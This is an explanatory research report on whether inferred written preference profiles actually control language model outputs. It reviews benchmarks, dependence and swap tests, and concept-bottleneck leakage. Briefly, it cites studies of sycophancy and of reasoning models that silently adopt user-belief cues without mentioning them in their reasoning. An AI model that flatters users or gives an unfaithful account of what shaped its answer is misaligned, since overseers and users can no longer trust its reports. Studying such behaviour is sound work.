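# Whether inferred preference profiles govern the behaviour of language models conditioned on them

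## Written preference profiles and what is claimed for them

A written preference profile is a short text in ordinary language that states what a particular person prefers or values. A language model, a program that produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time, receives the profile with a task and should do the task the way that person would like. Some people write their own profiles, but this report is about inferred profiles, which a program, usually another language model, writes from examples of the person's behaviour.

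The demand for profiles arises because standard training fits a model to the combined judgments of many people. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach fails people whose needs differ from the average. They sort the remedies by whether a system stores a person's preferences in prompt text, encoded vectors, trainable parameters, or databases that the model consults. Text is appealing mainly because people can read it, whereas vectors and parameters are long lists of numbers.

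### From evidence to profile to response

The idea of written preference profiles took shape in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the usual vector with "scrutable" language, which is short and clear enough for a person to review and edit directly. In their proposal, the system first writes a reliable and succinct description of someone's interests, then recommends items based only on that description. Personalized language models now use the same two steps.

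For example, a person we'll call Ruth has sent five emails to colleagues. She greets people by first name, gives her answer or request in the first sentence, puts her reasons after it, stops within six lines and signs with her initial. She uses no exclamation marks. These emails are the evidence, *E*. A language model, the profile writer, reads them and produces a text, *z*, that describes these habits.

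Later Ruth asks for an email declining an invitation to speak in May. This request is the task, *x*. The conditioned model, which need not be the model that wrote the profile, receives *x* and the profile, *z*, and produces a response, *y*. Because language models pick each token at random from a weighted list, *y* is a sample from p(y | x, z), the probability of each possible response given the task and the profile. Without a profile, the same model samples from p(y | x), which is its default behaviour. For Ruth's request, the default might be three warm paragraphs that reach the refusal in the second.

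*E* does not appear in p(y | x, z), so Ruth's old emails can affect the new one only through the words of the profile. Radlinski and colleagues require this in their proposal because, if the system had another source of information about Ruth, correcting the profile would correct only part of what the system uses.

One alternative is to skip the profile and paste the five emails into the prompt, so that the model samples from p(y | x, E). This is called in-context learning. It keeps all the information in the emails, whereas a summary always loses some. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that people's raw ratings carried more predictive information than profiles inferred from them. But examples take up a lot of room in the prompt, and Ruth cannot correct emails she has already sent.

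The other alternative is to train the model on the emails, adjusting its parameters until it writes like Ruth without a reminder. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, object that this becomes very expensive with millions of users and may undo the safety testing done before the model's release. But a profile in the prompt comes with no assurance that preferences will hold consistently over the turns of a conversation. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025), which changes parameters directly, names this consistency as the advantage of doing so.

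### Three forms of profile

Profiles come in three main forms. The samples below are invented, and all of them could come from Ruth's five emails.

| Form | Sample | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | "Ruth gives her answer in the first sentence and her reasons after it. She keeps emails under six lines, avoids exclamation marks and signs with her initial." | Describes the person the model is working for |
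| Persona | "You are Ruth, a busy museum curator with a dry manner. You think long apologies waste the reader's time." | Tells the model to answer as the person |
| Principle list | "Prefer the email that answers in the first sentence. Prefer the shorter email. Prefer the email without exclamation marks." | Gives rules, often for choosing between two drafts |

The persona goes furthest beyond the evidence. Five emails might show that Ruth is brief, but they would hardly show what she thinks of apologies in general. The meaning of "persona" varies between fields, and some researchers use it only for demographic facts such as age, education and politics. Principle lists, also called constitutions, have their own literature. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), for example, extracts rules like "select the more polite output" from records of which texts people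 preferred.

### CIPHER and PREDICT

Later methods for inferring preferences about writing follow the approach of two systems from 2024. Both systems are now dated because they ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but researchers still compare newer methods with them.

The first, CIPHER, comes from Gao and colleagues at Cornell and Microsoft Research. It uses the corrections people already make to a writing assistant's drafts. When someone's edits to a draft exceed a small threshold, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, and CIPHER stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. For the next document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones (one or five, depending on the version), merges their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt with an instruction that the model must use it.

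To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate a user with a fixed hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. The simulated user edited any draft that missed the preference, and the researchers counted the tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced this count by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. In a true-profile condition, where the assistant was given the hidden preferences, the reductions were 86 and 94 percent. GPT-4 could evidently act on a correct profile in this setting, but the same model wrote and judged the drafts, which makes agreement easier than with a real reader.

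One of the comparison methods inferred a single preference from all past edits, whatever the kind of document, and this wrong profile made its summaries worse. They needed 57,915 tokens of editing, against 48,269 for summaries written with no profile, so the profile did affect the output. Yet a more accurate profile did not reliably produce a better draft. Of the four versions of CIPHER, the one whose inferred preferences most often matched the true ones produced the drafts that needed the most editing, in both tasks. This is only weak evidence, because results varied a good deal between runs and the measure of a match was crude.

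Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, argued that inferring a preference in a single step gives broad, generic descriptions. Their system drafts a profile, has a model conditioned on it do the task, compares the result with what the person wrote, and revises the profile, up to three times. It also splits compound preferences into parts. For example, a liking for hypothetical narration with emojis becomes two entries, one for conditional expressions and one for emojis. Finally, a language model checks each part against the person's other texts, scoring it from −2 (strongly contradicted) to +2 (strongly confirmed), and PREDICT discards parts with a mean score below 0.25.

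The team also rebuilt the test. They found that in the CIPHER benchmark, a profile's accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the writing, partly because some hidden preferences, such as "clear", described what a language model does by default. Their replacement uses preferences that a model does not satisfy unprompted. On a scale where 0 is the default behaviour and 100 is the true-profile condition, PREDICT scored about 73 on the writing tasks, 41 points above CIPHER.

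Pasting the person's earlier texts into the prompt did as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries, where many of the hidden preferences concerned format, such as writing in the style of a screenplay. Supplying both the examples and the profile gave the best results, and this combination also performed best on average in the follow-up, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025).

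The most accurate arrangement puts Ruth's emails in the prompt beside her profile. This is a problem for anyone who wants profiles for the sake of control, which requires that the model learn her preferences only from the profile. If Ruth deletes the profile's line about exclamation marks, the model can still pick up the habit from her emails.

### What the authors claim

If raw examples often work as well, profiles need some advantage other than better output to justify their use. Researchers have proposed three such advantages.

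Nearly all of these papers claim, with varying strength, that people can read a profile, dispute it and change it. Gao and colleagues write that a learned description lets the user "view and modify" the preference. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, want people to be able to "inspect, contest, or correct" what a system has inferred, though their experiments apply the corrections to a fitted statistical model of choice, not to a prompted language model. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, make the strongest claim, that text is "inherently interpretable" and empowers users to "inspect, edit, and control" their profiles. For film recommendations, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives two concrete operations, deleting a wrongly inferred dislike and adding an interest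 in horror films. Radlinski and colleagues add that a person could write down an aspiration, which past behaviour cannot show. *SteerEval* (2026) is more cautious, naming transparency and scrutability as the main intended benefit and steerability only as a potential one.

Profiles are also short. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that using a profile instead of raw examples cuts token use tenfold each time the model does a task. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 53 tokens for profiles on one dataset, compared with 3,175 for raw examples. But writing a good profile also takes tokens. The full PREDICT procedure used about six times as many as a stripped-down version with a single inference step, so a profile must be used many times to save tokens overall.

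The third advantage is that any language model can read a profile written in English, whereas a vector is usable only by the model that produced it. Radlinski and colleagues imagined people keeping a summary of their interests and deciding which services to share it with. Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries work across models by giving theirs to different ones, and found improvements of between 0.76 and 8.70 percent depending on the task and the receiving model. Those figures don't show what happens when the owner of a summary rewrites a line of it.

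### Readable, true and governing

The word "control" in these claims covers three different things, and a system can have any of them without the others.

A profile is readable if a person can understand it with reasonable effort. Readability depends only on the text, and anyone can check it by reading. Radlinski and colleagues insist on a maximum length because a longer summary captures more but takes more work to scrutinize.

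A profile is true if it accurately describes the person. Researchers can check this by asking the person or by testing whether the profile predicts choices that the profile writer has not seen. The two checks can disagree because people often choose differently from what they say they prefer. A profile can also mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), the profiles were based on online reviews with an average rating of four out of five, and the vast majority of the profiles contained only likes. Some researchers now aim for truth directly. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), for example, trains its profile writer to describe the person faithfully, without tuning the text to any one task.

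A profile governs a model if changing the profile's text changes the model's behaviour in the way the text indicates, and only where the change is relevant. Suppose Ruth replaces "signs with her initial" with "signs with her full name". The sign-off of her next email should change, but its length should not. If her next request is for a spreadsheet formula, the response should not change at all. In the notation above, a profile has no influence when p(y | x, z) equals p(y | x). A difference between the two is not enough for the profile to govern the model, because the difference must also match the profile's text.

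Neither reading a profile nor comparing it with the person can settle whether it governs a model's behaviour. Radlinski and colleagues describe an older recommender that showed people readable sentences about their tastes but computed its recommendations from numerical weights that the sentences left out. Even an accurate profile can fail to govern, since Gao and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model "could be incapable of adeptly using the correct preference". Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a flat list of principles also leaves open how they combine into a decision. The extra editing caused by CIPHER's ill-fitting rival suggests that an inaccurate profile may still govern behaviour very well.

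Good output does not prove that a profile governs the model's behaviour either. Adherence, the share of responses that agree with the profile, counts agreement whatever its cause. A model that writes clear prose for everyone will score high on a profile that includes a preference for clear prose. *Less Is Personal* (2026) makes a related argument about personalization in general, that researchers should separate the benefit specific to one user from improvements any user would have received.

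Besides the writing tasks, the PREDICT experiments included a small grid world in which an agent collects coloured shapes. The researchers used a fixed rule to convert the inferred likes and dislikes into targets for a conventional route-planning program, so changing "likes red" to "likes blue" necessarily changes the targets to match. A language model that receives Ruth's profile has no such rule inside it, so whether her edit affects the next email has to be tested by experiment. The rest of this report examines this third claim, that the profile governs the model's behaviour.

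## What would show that a profile governs a model

Suppose a model gives short replies to 60 percent of requests without a profile and to 62 percent with a profile that specifies short replies. Adherence is 62 percent, but the profile's effect is only 2 percentage points, because almost all of those replies would have been short anyway.

Adherence can rank two profiles in the wrong order. Suppose that a model without a profile gives short replies to 60 percent of requests and long replies to the other 40 percent. A profile that specifies short replies raises their share to 62 percent, and one that specifies long replies raises theirs to 60 percent. The long-reply profile has slightly lower adherence, but its effect is ten times as large, at 20 percentage points compared with 2.

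For this reason Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a model moves from its default behaviour. They put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" in the prompt as principles, then asked the model yes-or-no questions about other statements on the same trait, in this case conscientiousness. For each trait and direction they calculated a score:

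γ = [W(p₀, p₊) − W(pₖ, p₊)] / W(p₋, p₊)

p₀ is the distribution of answers with no principles in the prompt, and pₖ is the distribution with k of them. The extremes p₊ and p₋ are the distributions in which every answer falls on the positive or the negative side. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With each distribution reduced to a single share, the short-reply profile scores (0.40 − 0.38) / 1 = 0.02. The score is negative when the principles push the answers the wrong way.

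Many models of the time could be steered only to a limited extent, partly because their default answers already leaned to one side. If a model already writes short replies 95 percent of the time, a profile that favours short replies can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, so a small increase doesn't show that the profile fails to govern the model. A fair test needs preferences that the default behaviour does not already satisfy.

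### Measuring dependence

The steerability score covers one trait at a time. Information theory offers a measure that covers any change in the response, the conditional mutual information between response and profile given the task:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

X, Y and Z stand for the task, the response and the profile as they vary over a whole test. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the response for someone who knows the task but not which profile the model received. H(Y | X, Z) is the uncertainty for someone who knows both. The difference is how much knowing the profile reduces uncertainty about the response when the task is already known.

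This quantity is never negative. *Steerable by Design* (2026) states, in its theory of models trained on control signals, that this quantity is zero exactly when the output and the control text are independent given the context. A model that completely ignores its profiles therefore has zero dependence, even if its adherence is high.

The hypothetical models below show what the measure detects and misses. Half the users have a profile that specifies short replies, half have one that specifies long replies, and the only thing measured is whether a reply is short. A model that always followed the profile would have a dependence of 1 bit.

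| Invented model | Short replies, no profile | Short replies, "short" profile | Short replies, "long" profile | Adherence | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely responds | 60% | 62% | 58% | 52% | 0.001 bits |
| Mostly obeys | 60% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Shortens for any profile | 60% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Does the opposite | 60% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The model that shortens its replies for any profile has zero dependence, although removing the profile would change its share of short replies by 20 points. This is because H(Y | X) describes the model's behaviour averaged over all the profiles in the test, which can differ from its behaviour without a profile. Removing a profile and swapping it for another person's are therefore separate tests, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Dependence also doesn't distinguish following a profile from doing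 the opposite, since the model in the last row does the opposite of what its profiles specify and depends on them as much as a model that follows them.

Nobody can list every possible reply to Ruth's request and its probability, so researchers estimate dependence from individual texts. The measure can also be written as the average of log [p(y | x, z) / p̄(y | x)], where p̄ is the probability averaged over profiles. Each text contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the right profile than under that average. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) uses a ratio of this form to find which tokens in a training example depend on the task, by scoring each token with and without the task text.

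Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, developed such an estimate for translation systems that receive the neighbouring sentences as context. They scored the same reference translation with and without the context, using a single model for both scores so that only the context could explain the difference. They started from the premise that a system able to use context may not do so. In one example, "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" follows a sentence about the Church, which is feminine in German. A system that received both sentences still translated "it" with the neuter pronoun. Giving a system more context did not reliably make it use more, and sometimes it used less.

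Applied to profiles, this method measures how much the profile raises the probability of a given text, usually one that the person wrote. If the profile is wrong and the model follows it closely, the person's own text becomes less likely and the score turns negative, even though the model's output depends strongly on the profile. A low score can therefore mean either that the model ignored the profile or that the profile misdescribed the person.

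### What dependence leaves open

A profile governs a model only if the model's behaviour depends on the profile and the profile's effect meets several further conditions.

Any effect on the model's responses has to come from what the profile states about this person. Profiles differ in length, topic and format as well as in preferences, and any of these could alter a response. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work in which most of the benefit of added context came from uses with no clear interpretation, such as noise that made the trained system more robust. Matched controls reduce this problem by replacing a person's records with similar ones from someone else. *Less Is Personal* cautions that even this comparison only estimates the effect of replacing the records, conditional on the quality of the match, and does not isolate a causal effect of the user's identity.

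To govern a model, a profile must also change its behaviour in the right direction and by the right amount. Suppose Ruth's profile specifies emails under six lines. If adding that preference makes her emails longer, the model depends on the profile but isn't governed by it. If it shrinks every email to four words, the emails change in the right direction but by too much.

The profile should also affect only those responses to which it is relevant. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) separates a person's profile, which stays the same across requests, from the preference that should guide a particular response, which depends on the request. In an example from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked how GDP differs from GNP began its answer "Given your background as a retired police officer" and compared GDP to crime statistics. The response clearly depended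 on the profile, even though the profile was irrelevant to the question.

One good response does not show that a profile governs a model, because a profile that shapes the first reply may have lost its effect by the twentieth. Other information left in the prompt, such as Ruth's old emails or past conversation, should not override the profile either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), uses a design that can detect such overriding. It varies the profile independently of a preceding conversation of 32,000 tokens, giving 13 conditions over the same 3,298 test questions. One condition pairs a user's profile with a conversation that fits a different persona. If the answers in that condition follow the conversation, the conversation has overridden the profile.

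### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour call the property at issue faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case because the judge will act on it.

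They advise keeping human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system works.

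Ruth's approval of a profile she has read shows that it is plausible, and perhaps that it is true, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any claim that a method is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it, and the same applies to the claim that a profile is interpretable because it is in English.

Profiles have an advantage over the after-the-fact explanations that these authors mainly had in mind. Such an explanation has no influence on the decision, whereas a profile is part of the input, so researchers can change it and watch the result. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests of this kind for explanations that mark parts of an input as important. Deleting those parts should change the decision, and deleting the others should not.

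They also argue against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful, because a determined critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They recommend asking how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The same approach suits profiles, since a profile might reliably govern the sign-off of Ruth's emails but only sometimes govern their tone.

Asking a model whether a profile affected its answer, or reading the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, is a shortcut that may be unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 reasoning models cues about a user's beliefs, either in the user's message or through a tool such as an email search, and counted how often the models adopted the cue without mentioning it. In 74 of 75 comparisons, they did so more often when the cue came through a tool. The median gap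 was under 5 percentage points when the tool returned a direct summary of the user's beliefs and about 15 points when it returned raw notes. So reasoning that leaves out the profile is poor evidence that the profile had no effect. The GDP answer shows that a model may also mention a profile that has no bearing on the question.

### Readable layers that carry more than they state

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in concept bottleneck models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built two-stage image classifiers. One model first estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, from a knee x-ray. It then grades the severity of the arthritis from those ten values alone. This model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and a radiologist who noticed a mistaken value for bone spurs could correct it and see the grade change.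 The x-ray corresponds to the evidence, the ten values to the profile and the grade to the response.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the middle layer restricted what information got through. They reduced the layer to a single concept and compared the model with one that received that concept's true value. The true value should predict the grade better, since the model has to estimate it. But when they trained both stages together, the model did far better. For one concept, its typical error in the grade was 0.47, against 0.80 with the true value. The number labelled as one feature of the knee was carrying other information about the grade. Training the stages separately removed nearly all of this advantage, giving an error of 0.79.

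Separate training does not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. The first stage expressed each concept as a probability, which varied with how much the image resembled a four or a five and so gave the second stage information about which digit it was.

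*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a simple test to expose such leaks. It shuffled the concept labels across images, so that they no longer carried information about the picture, and retrained several models. Accuracy fell to chance or close to it in models with a real bottleneck. One earlier design, whose second stage reads continuous concept scores, stayed almost as accurate as before.

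A written profile has no decimals that could carry extra information, so this leak can't occur in the same form. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than expected, and text has its own unstated features, such as word choice, length and order. While developing PROSE, the successor to PREDICT, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at first sorted the statements in each profile by length. To a human reader, the sorted profile states the same preferences, but performance was 11 percent lower on average than when they kept the order in which the language model had written the statements.

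A more obvious leak occurs when information bypasses the middle layer. Koh and colleagues point out that if a classifier sees both the concepts and the raw image, nobody can change a single concept in isolation, because the image still affects the prediction. Pasting Ruth's old emails in beside her profile lets them affect the model's output in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the usual view, that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that any realistic list of concepts is incomplete, so a model confined to it will often be inaccurate. On this view, some leakage is benign if training also rewards accurate predictions when a person has set all the concepts by hand. The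 same could be true of Ruth's emails, which hold details that no short profile could include. But the defence depends on that training, and when a language model simply receives a profile and some emails in its prompt, nothing ensures that it will follow a corrected line in the profile when the emails contradict it. Both sides accept the same practical test of changing a concept and checking whether the prediction responds as it should.

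### A wrong profile or an ignored one

When Ruth's email comes out too long, the profile may have omitted her six-line limit, or the model may have ignored it. The output looks the same either way, but the two faults need different repairs. The true-profile condition distinguishes them by giving the model the person's actual preferences. The profile writer is at fault if the model does well with these but badly with the inferred ones, and the conditioned model is at fault if it does badly with both.

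The most useful results of this kind come from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' 2025 study of PROSE and its benchmark, PLUME. PROSE keeps PREDICT's final check on each inferred preference and its cycle of drafting and revision, which now runs for up to five rounds.

PLUME has nine simulated users, five who want summaries and four who want emails. Each has four preferences. For example, one wants rhyming summaries in the style of a screenplay, with modern slang and plenty of semicolons. GPT-4o plays the users and writes five sample texts for each. The researchers tested four conditioned models, all now dated: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model also wrote the profiles it was conditioned on.

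GPT-4o then scored every output against each true preference on a scale from −2 (the text clearly contradicts the preference) to +2 (the text clearly exhibits it), with 0 for neither. The table gives the mean scores over both tasks and all four models. The last column shows where each score falls between the default behaviour and the true-profile condition.

| What the model receives | Mean score | Share of the possible gain |
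|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER profile (one earlier document) | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE profile | 1.07 | 73% |
| Raw examples | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE profile and raw examples | 1.49 | 88% |
| True profile | 1.83 | 100% |

The default score of −1.00 means that the models' ordinary writing tended to contradict these preferences, so default behaviour alone can't explain a high score. With a PROSE profile, the mean is 0.93 below the maximum of 2. Replacing the inferred profile with the true one raises the mean by 0.76, so that much of the gap is due to poor inference. The remaining 0.17 is due to the models following the true profile imperfectly.

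The results for individual models support this reading. Given the true profile, the smallest model did as well as GPT-4o, and the loss in following was between 0.15 and 0.19 for all four models. The loss in inference ranged from 1.18 for the smallest model to 0.48 for GPT-4o. Stronger models were much better at working out what a person wanted but no better at acting on it once told, though scores this close to the maximum left little room to improve.

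The split is only approximate, partly because the judge is imprecise. When the researchers had it compare the true preferences with themselves, it gave an average of 3.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, so part of the 0.17 may be the judge's error. The inferred profiles were also longer, at roughly 450 to 530 characters with GPT-4o, compared with about 120 for the true ones. A model may follow a long and partly mistaken list less closely than a short and correct one, and any such loss is included in the part of the split attributed to poor inference.

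Some statements in the inferred profiles seem to have had little or no effect. PROSE's checking step removed entries such as "be concise and direct", which the models tended to be anyway, and "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one source text. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that removing these entries changed the output little. Someone reading the uncorrected profile could not have told them from the entries that affected the output.

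Adding raw examples to PROSE raised the writing score from 1.07 to 1.49, the best result among methods that inferred preferences. But the judge rated the profiles slightly less similar to the true preferences than those from PROSE alone, at 1.37 out of 4 against 1.49. The improvement must therefore have come largely from the examples, though a researcher who saw only the writing scores might have credited the profile.

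### Why the older benchmark could not tell

PLUME replaced PRELUDE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for CIPHER. A benchmark can distinguish a wrong profile from an ignored one only if a better profile can visibly improve the writing, and in PRELUDE it often could not. Some of PRELUDE's preferences, such as "clear", match what models do by default, and others, such as "skillful foreshadowing", are too vague to make much difference. Four of the five preference sets for summaries also include "short", "brief" or "concise". On PRELUDE's emails, writing scored 0.86 on the judge's scale with no profile and 1.57 with the true profile, so even a perfect profile could add only 0.71. On PLUME's emails, the corresponding scores were −0.91 and 1.95, a difference of 2.86.

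PRELUDE's measurements also had faults. PRELUDE counted a profile as correct if an automatic similarity score placed it closer to the right set of preferences than to any other. By this standard, an empty profile was correct for 25 percent of emails and a PROSE profile for 1 percent. To score the writing, PRELUDE counted the changes needed to turn a draft into the user's version. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two haiku and one plain sentence about hot dogs. By this kind of count, one haiku was closer to the plain sentence than to the other haiku.

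The editing procedure also affected the simulated user. In one demonstration, the assistant had wrongly inferred a preference for questions and answers. The user, who wanted a text for young children, simplified the draft's language but left the questions in place, so the assistant's mistake became part of the evidence about the user. In PLUME the user writes each text independently.

To compare the benchmarks, the researchers gave models every possible subset of a user's true preferences, from none to all, and measured the correlation between the quality of the profile and the quality of the writing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.

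| Measures compared | PRELUDE | PLUME |
|---|---|---|
| Profile accuracy and amount of editing (lower is better, so a negative value is expected) | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Judged similarity of profile and judged match of writing, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| The same, emails only | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The old measures work no better on the new benchmark, so PLUME needed both new preferences and new measures. Its correlation of 0.73 is modest evidence that the profile affects the output, because the researchers controlled which statements the model received, and the writing matched more of the preferences as the profile became more complete. But profile length predicted writing quality almost as well, at 0.71, since longer subsets were also more complete. These figures don't show that each statement had its own effect. Showing that would take an edit test.

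### How far the PLUME results reach

Each PLUME task is a single short text, so the 0.17 loss in following doesn't measure how well a model follows a profile by the tenth reply in a conversation. The benchmark also lacks tasks to which the preferences don't apply, which a test of relevance would need.

GPT-4o simulates the users, judges the results and is one of the four conditioned models. The researchers also ran a study in which 16 people chose writing based on both PROSE and examples over writing based on examples alone 69.4 percent of the time. This supports the judge's ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that the participants' choices reflected what the profiles stated.

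Later studies take more care over the judge. *HyperTrace* (2026) scores the profile and the response separately, and uses models from different companies for inference and judging because models tend to favour their own output. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the information it is given about the user. Without the user's profile, the judge preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5 percent of comparisons. With the true profile, this fell to 54.8 percent for the same responses. A scrambled profile still produced 43 percent of this shift, about 3 points, apparently because the presence of any profile affects the verdict. A judge therefore needs a swap test, as a conditioned model does.

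Because PLUME's preferences differ from the models' default behaviour, their effect is easy to see, and they have become a convenient test of whether models follow preferences. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), for example, supplies them directly, rather than inferring them, to test a method that changes a model's internal activity. But the choice of preferences also limits what the test can show. Rhyme, emojis and the style of old radio broadcasts are conspicuous, and the researchers picked preferences that would not conflict with one another. The prompt also told the models to "heavily emphasize" them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses a similar instruction, to "closely follow and strongly emphasize" what the model has inferred.

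Such wording raises the score because the scale's top mark is "clearly exhibits" and there is no penalty for overdoing a preference. But Ruth wants the answer first, six lines at most and no exclamation marks. If a model heavily emphasized her dry manner, she would have to rewrite the email.

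## Removing the profile or replacing it with another person's

The most direct way to test whether a profile matters is to remove it. Suppose a model writes Ruth's refusal email in four lines when it has her profile and in three paragraphs when it doesn't. The profile has changed the email, but anyone else's profile might have shortened it just as much. A researcher can check this with a swap test, replacing Ruth's profile with her colleague Omar's and comparing the two emails.

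The measured effect of removing or replacing a profile can differ more than tenfold for a single model, depending on the method.

### What each comparison can show

Removing the profile after training, with everything else unchanged, shows whether the profile changes the model's output. But if the model was always trained with a profile, it may do badly without one simply because the input differs from its training data. This would make the profile look more useful than it is.

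A second model, trained from the start without profiles, is a fairer baseline because it has learned to do as well as it can from the task alone. Comparing the two models measures what profiles add overall, though two training runs also differ by chance. An off-the-shelf model not trained on profiles doesn't need this second baseline, since it normally works without a profile.

Replacing a person's profile with a random person's changes the content but still leaves a profile in the prompt, so a difference in results shows that the content matters. However, the wrong profile may also make the model perform worse than it would with no profile. If a model scores 70 without a profile, 72 with the right one and 62 with a random one, the swap lowers the score by 10 points even though the right profile adds only 2.

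If the replacement profile belongs to a matched control, someone who resembles Ruth in topic, length and format, any remaining gap is better evidence that the model uses something particular to her. But a profile can govern the model's behaviour without producing such a gap. If Ruth's closest match also writes six-line emails with the answer first, a model that follows the profile exactly should write the same email with either one. A small gap doesn't prove that the model ignored the profile.

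Swap tests usually compare the output with what the original person wrote or chose. If the score falls when Omar's profile replaces Ruth's, the output has become less like Ruth's responses, but the score doesn't show whether it has become more like Omar's, as it should if his profile governs the model.

### A swap test with graded controls

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful swap test so far. Its model assigned each news article to one of 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same user. Nobody wrote a profile from those articles, so this is a test of raw evidence. Small trained networks compressed the six articles into eight vectors and fed them to Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now dated language model whose own parameters stayed fixed.

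The researchers trained the system three times from different random starting points and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users. They kept each trained system fixed and changed only the history. For the "similar user" condition, they paired users to make the histories as similar as possible, measuring similarity with numerical representations of the text. They also built composite histories from several other users' articles, chosen so that the set as a whole resembled the target user's history. One composite also matched the category of each article it replaced.

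| History the model received | Accuracy | Change from own history, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own articles | 79.4% | – |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4% | −0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | −1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | −2.3 |
| Category labels of the user's own articles, without text | 76.7% | −2.7 |
| A similar user's articles | 75.8% | −3.6 |
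| None, hidden only at test time | 74.5% | −4.8 |
| A random user's articles | 69.2% | −10.1 |
| Category labels of a random user's articles, without text | 68.0% | −11.4 |

Always guessing the most common category would score 47.6 percent. The model gave a valid category label more than 99 percent of the time in every condition, so invalid answers don't explain the gaps.

Hiding the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points below the one trained with them. More than half of the history's apparent benefit therefore came from testing the model in a condition it had not been trained for.

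Replacing the user's history with a random user's gave the largest gap, at 10.1 points. But the model did 5.3 points worse with a random user's history than with the history hidden, so about half of the gap was harm from the wrong history. The harm was 7.9 points, or 78 percent of the gap, when measured against the model trained without histories.

To test what the model used from the histories, Romanova and colleagues replaced each article with its category label, such as "politics". The gap between the user's own labels and a random user's labels was 8.7 points, or 86 percent of the gap for full articles. The effect of swapping in a random user's history therefore seems to come mainly from the change of topic. But the model was not just copying the most frequent label, because a majority vote over the six labels scored only 43.6 percent.

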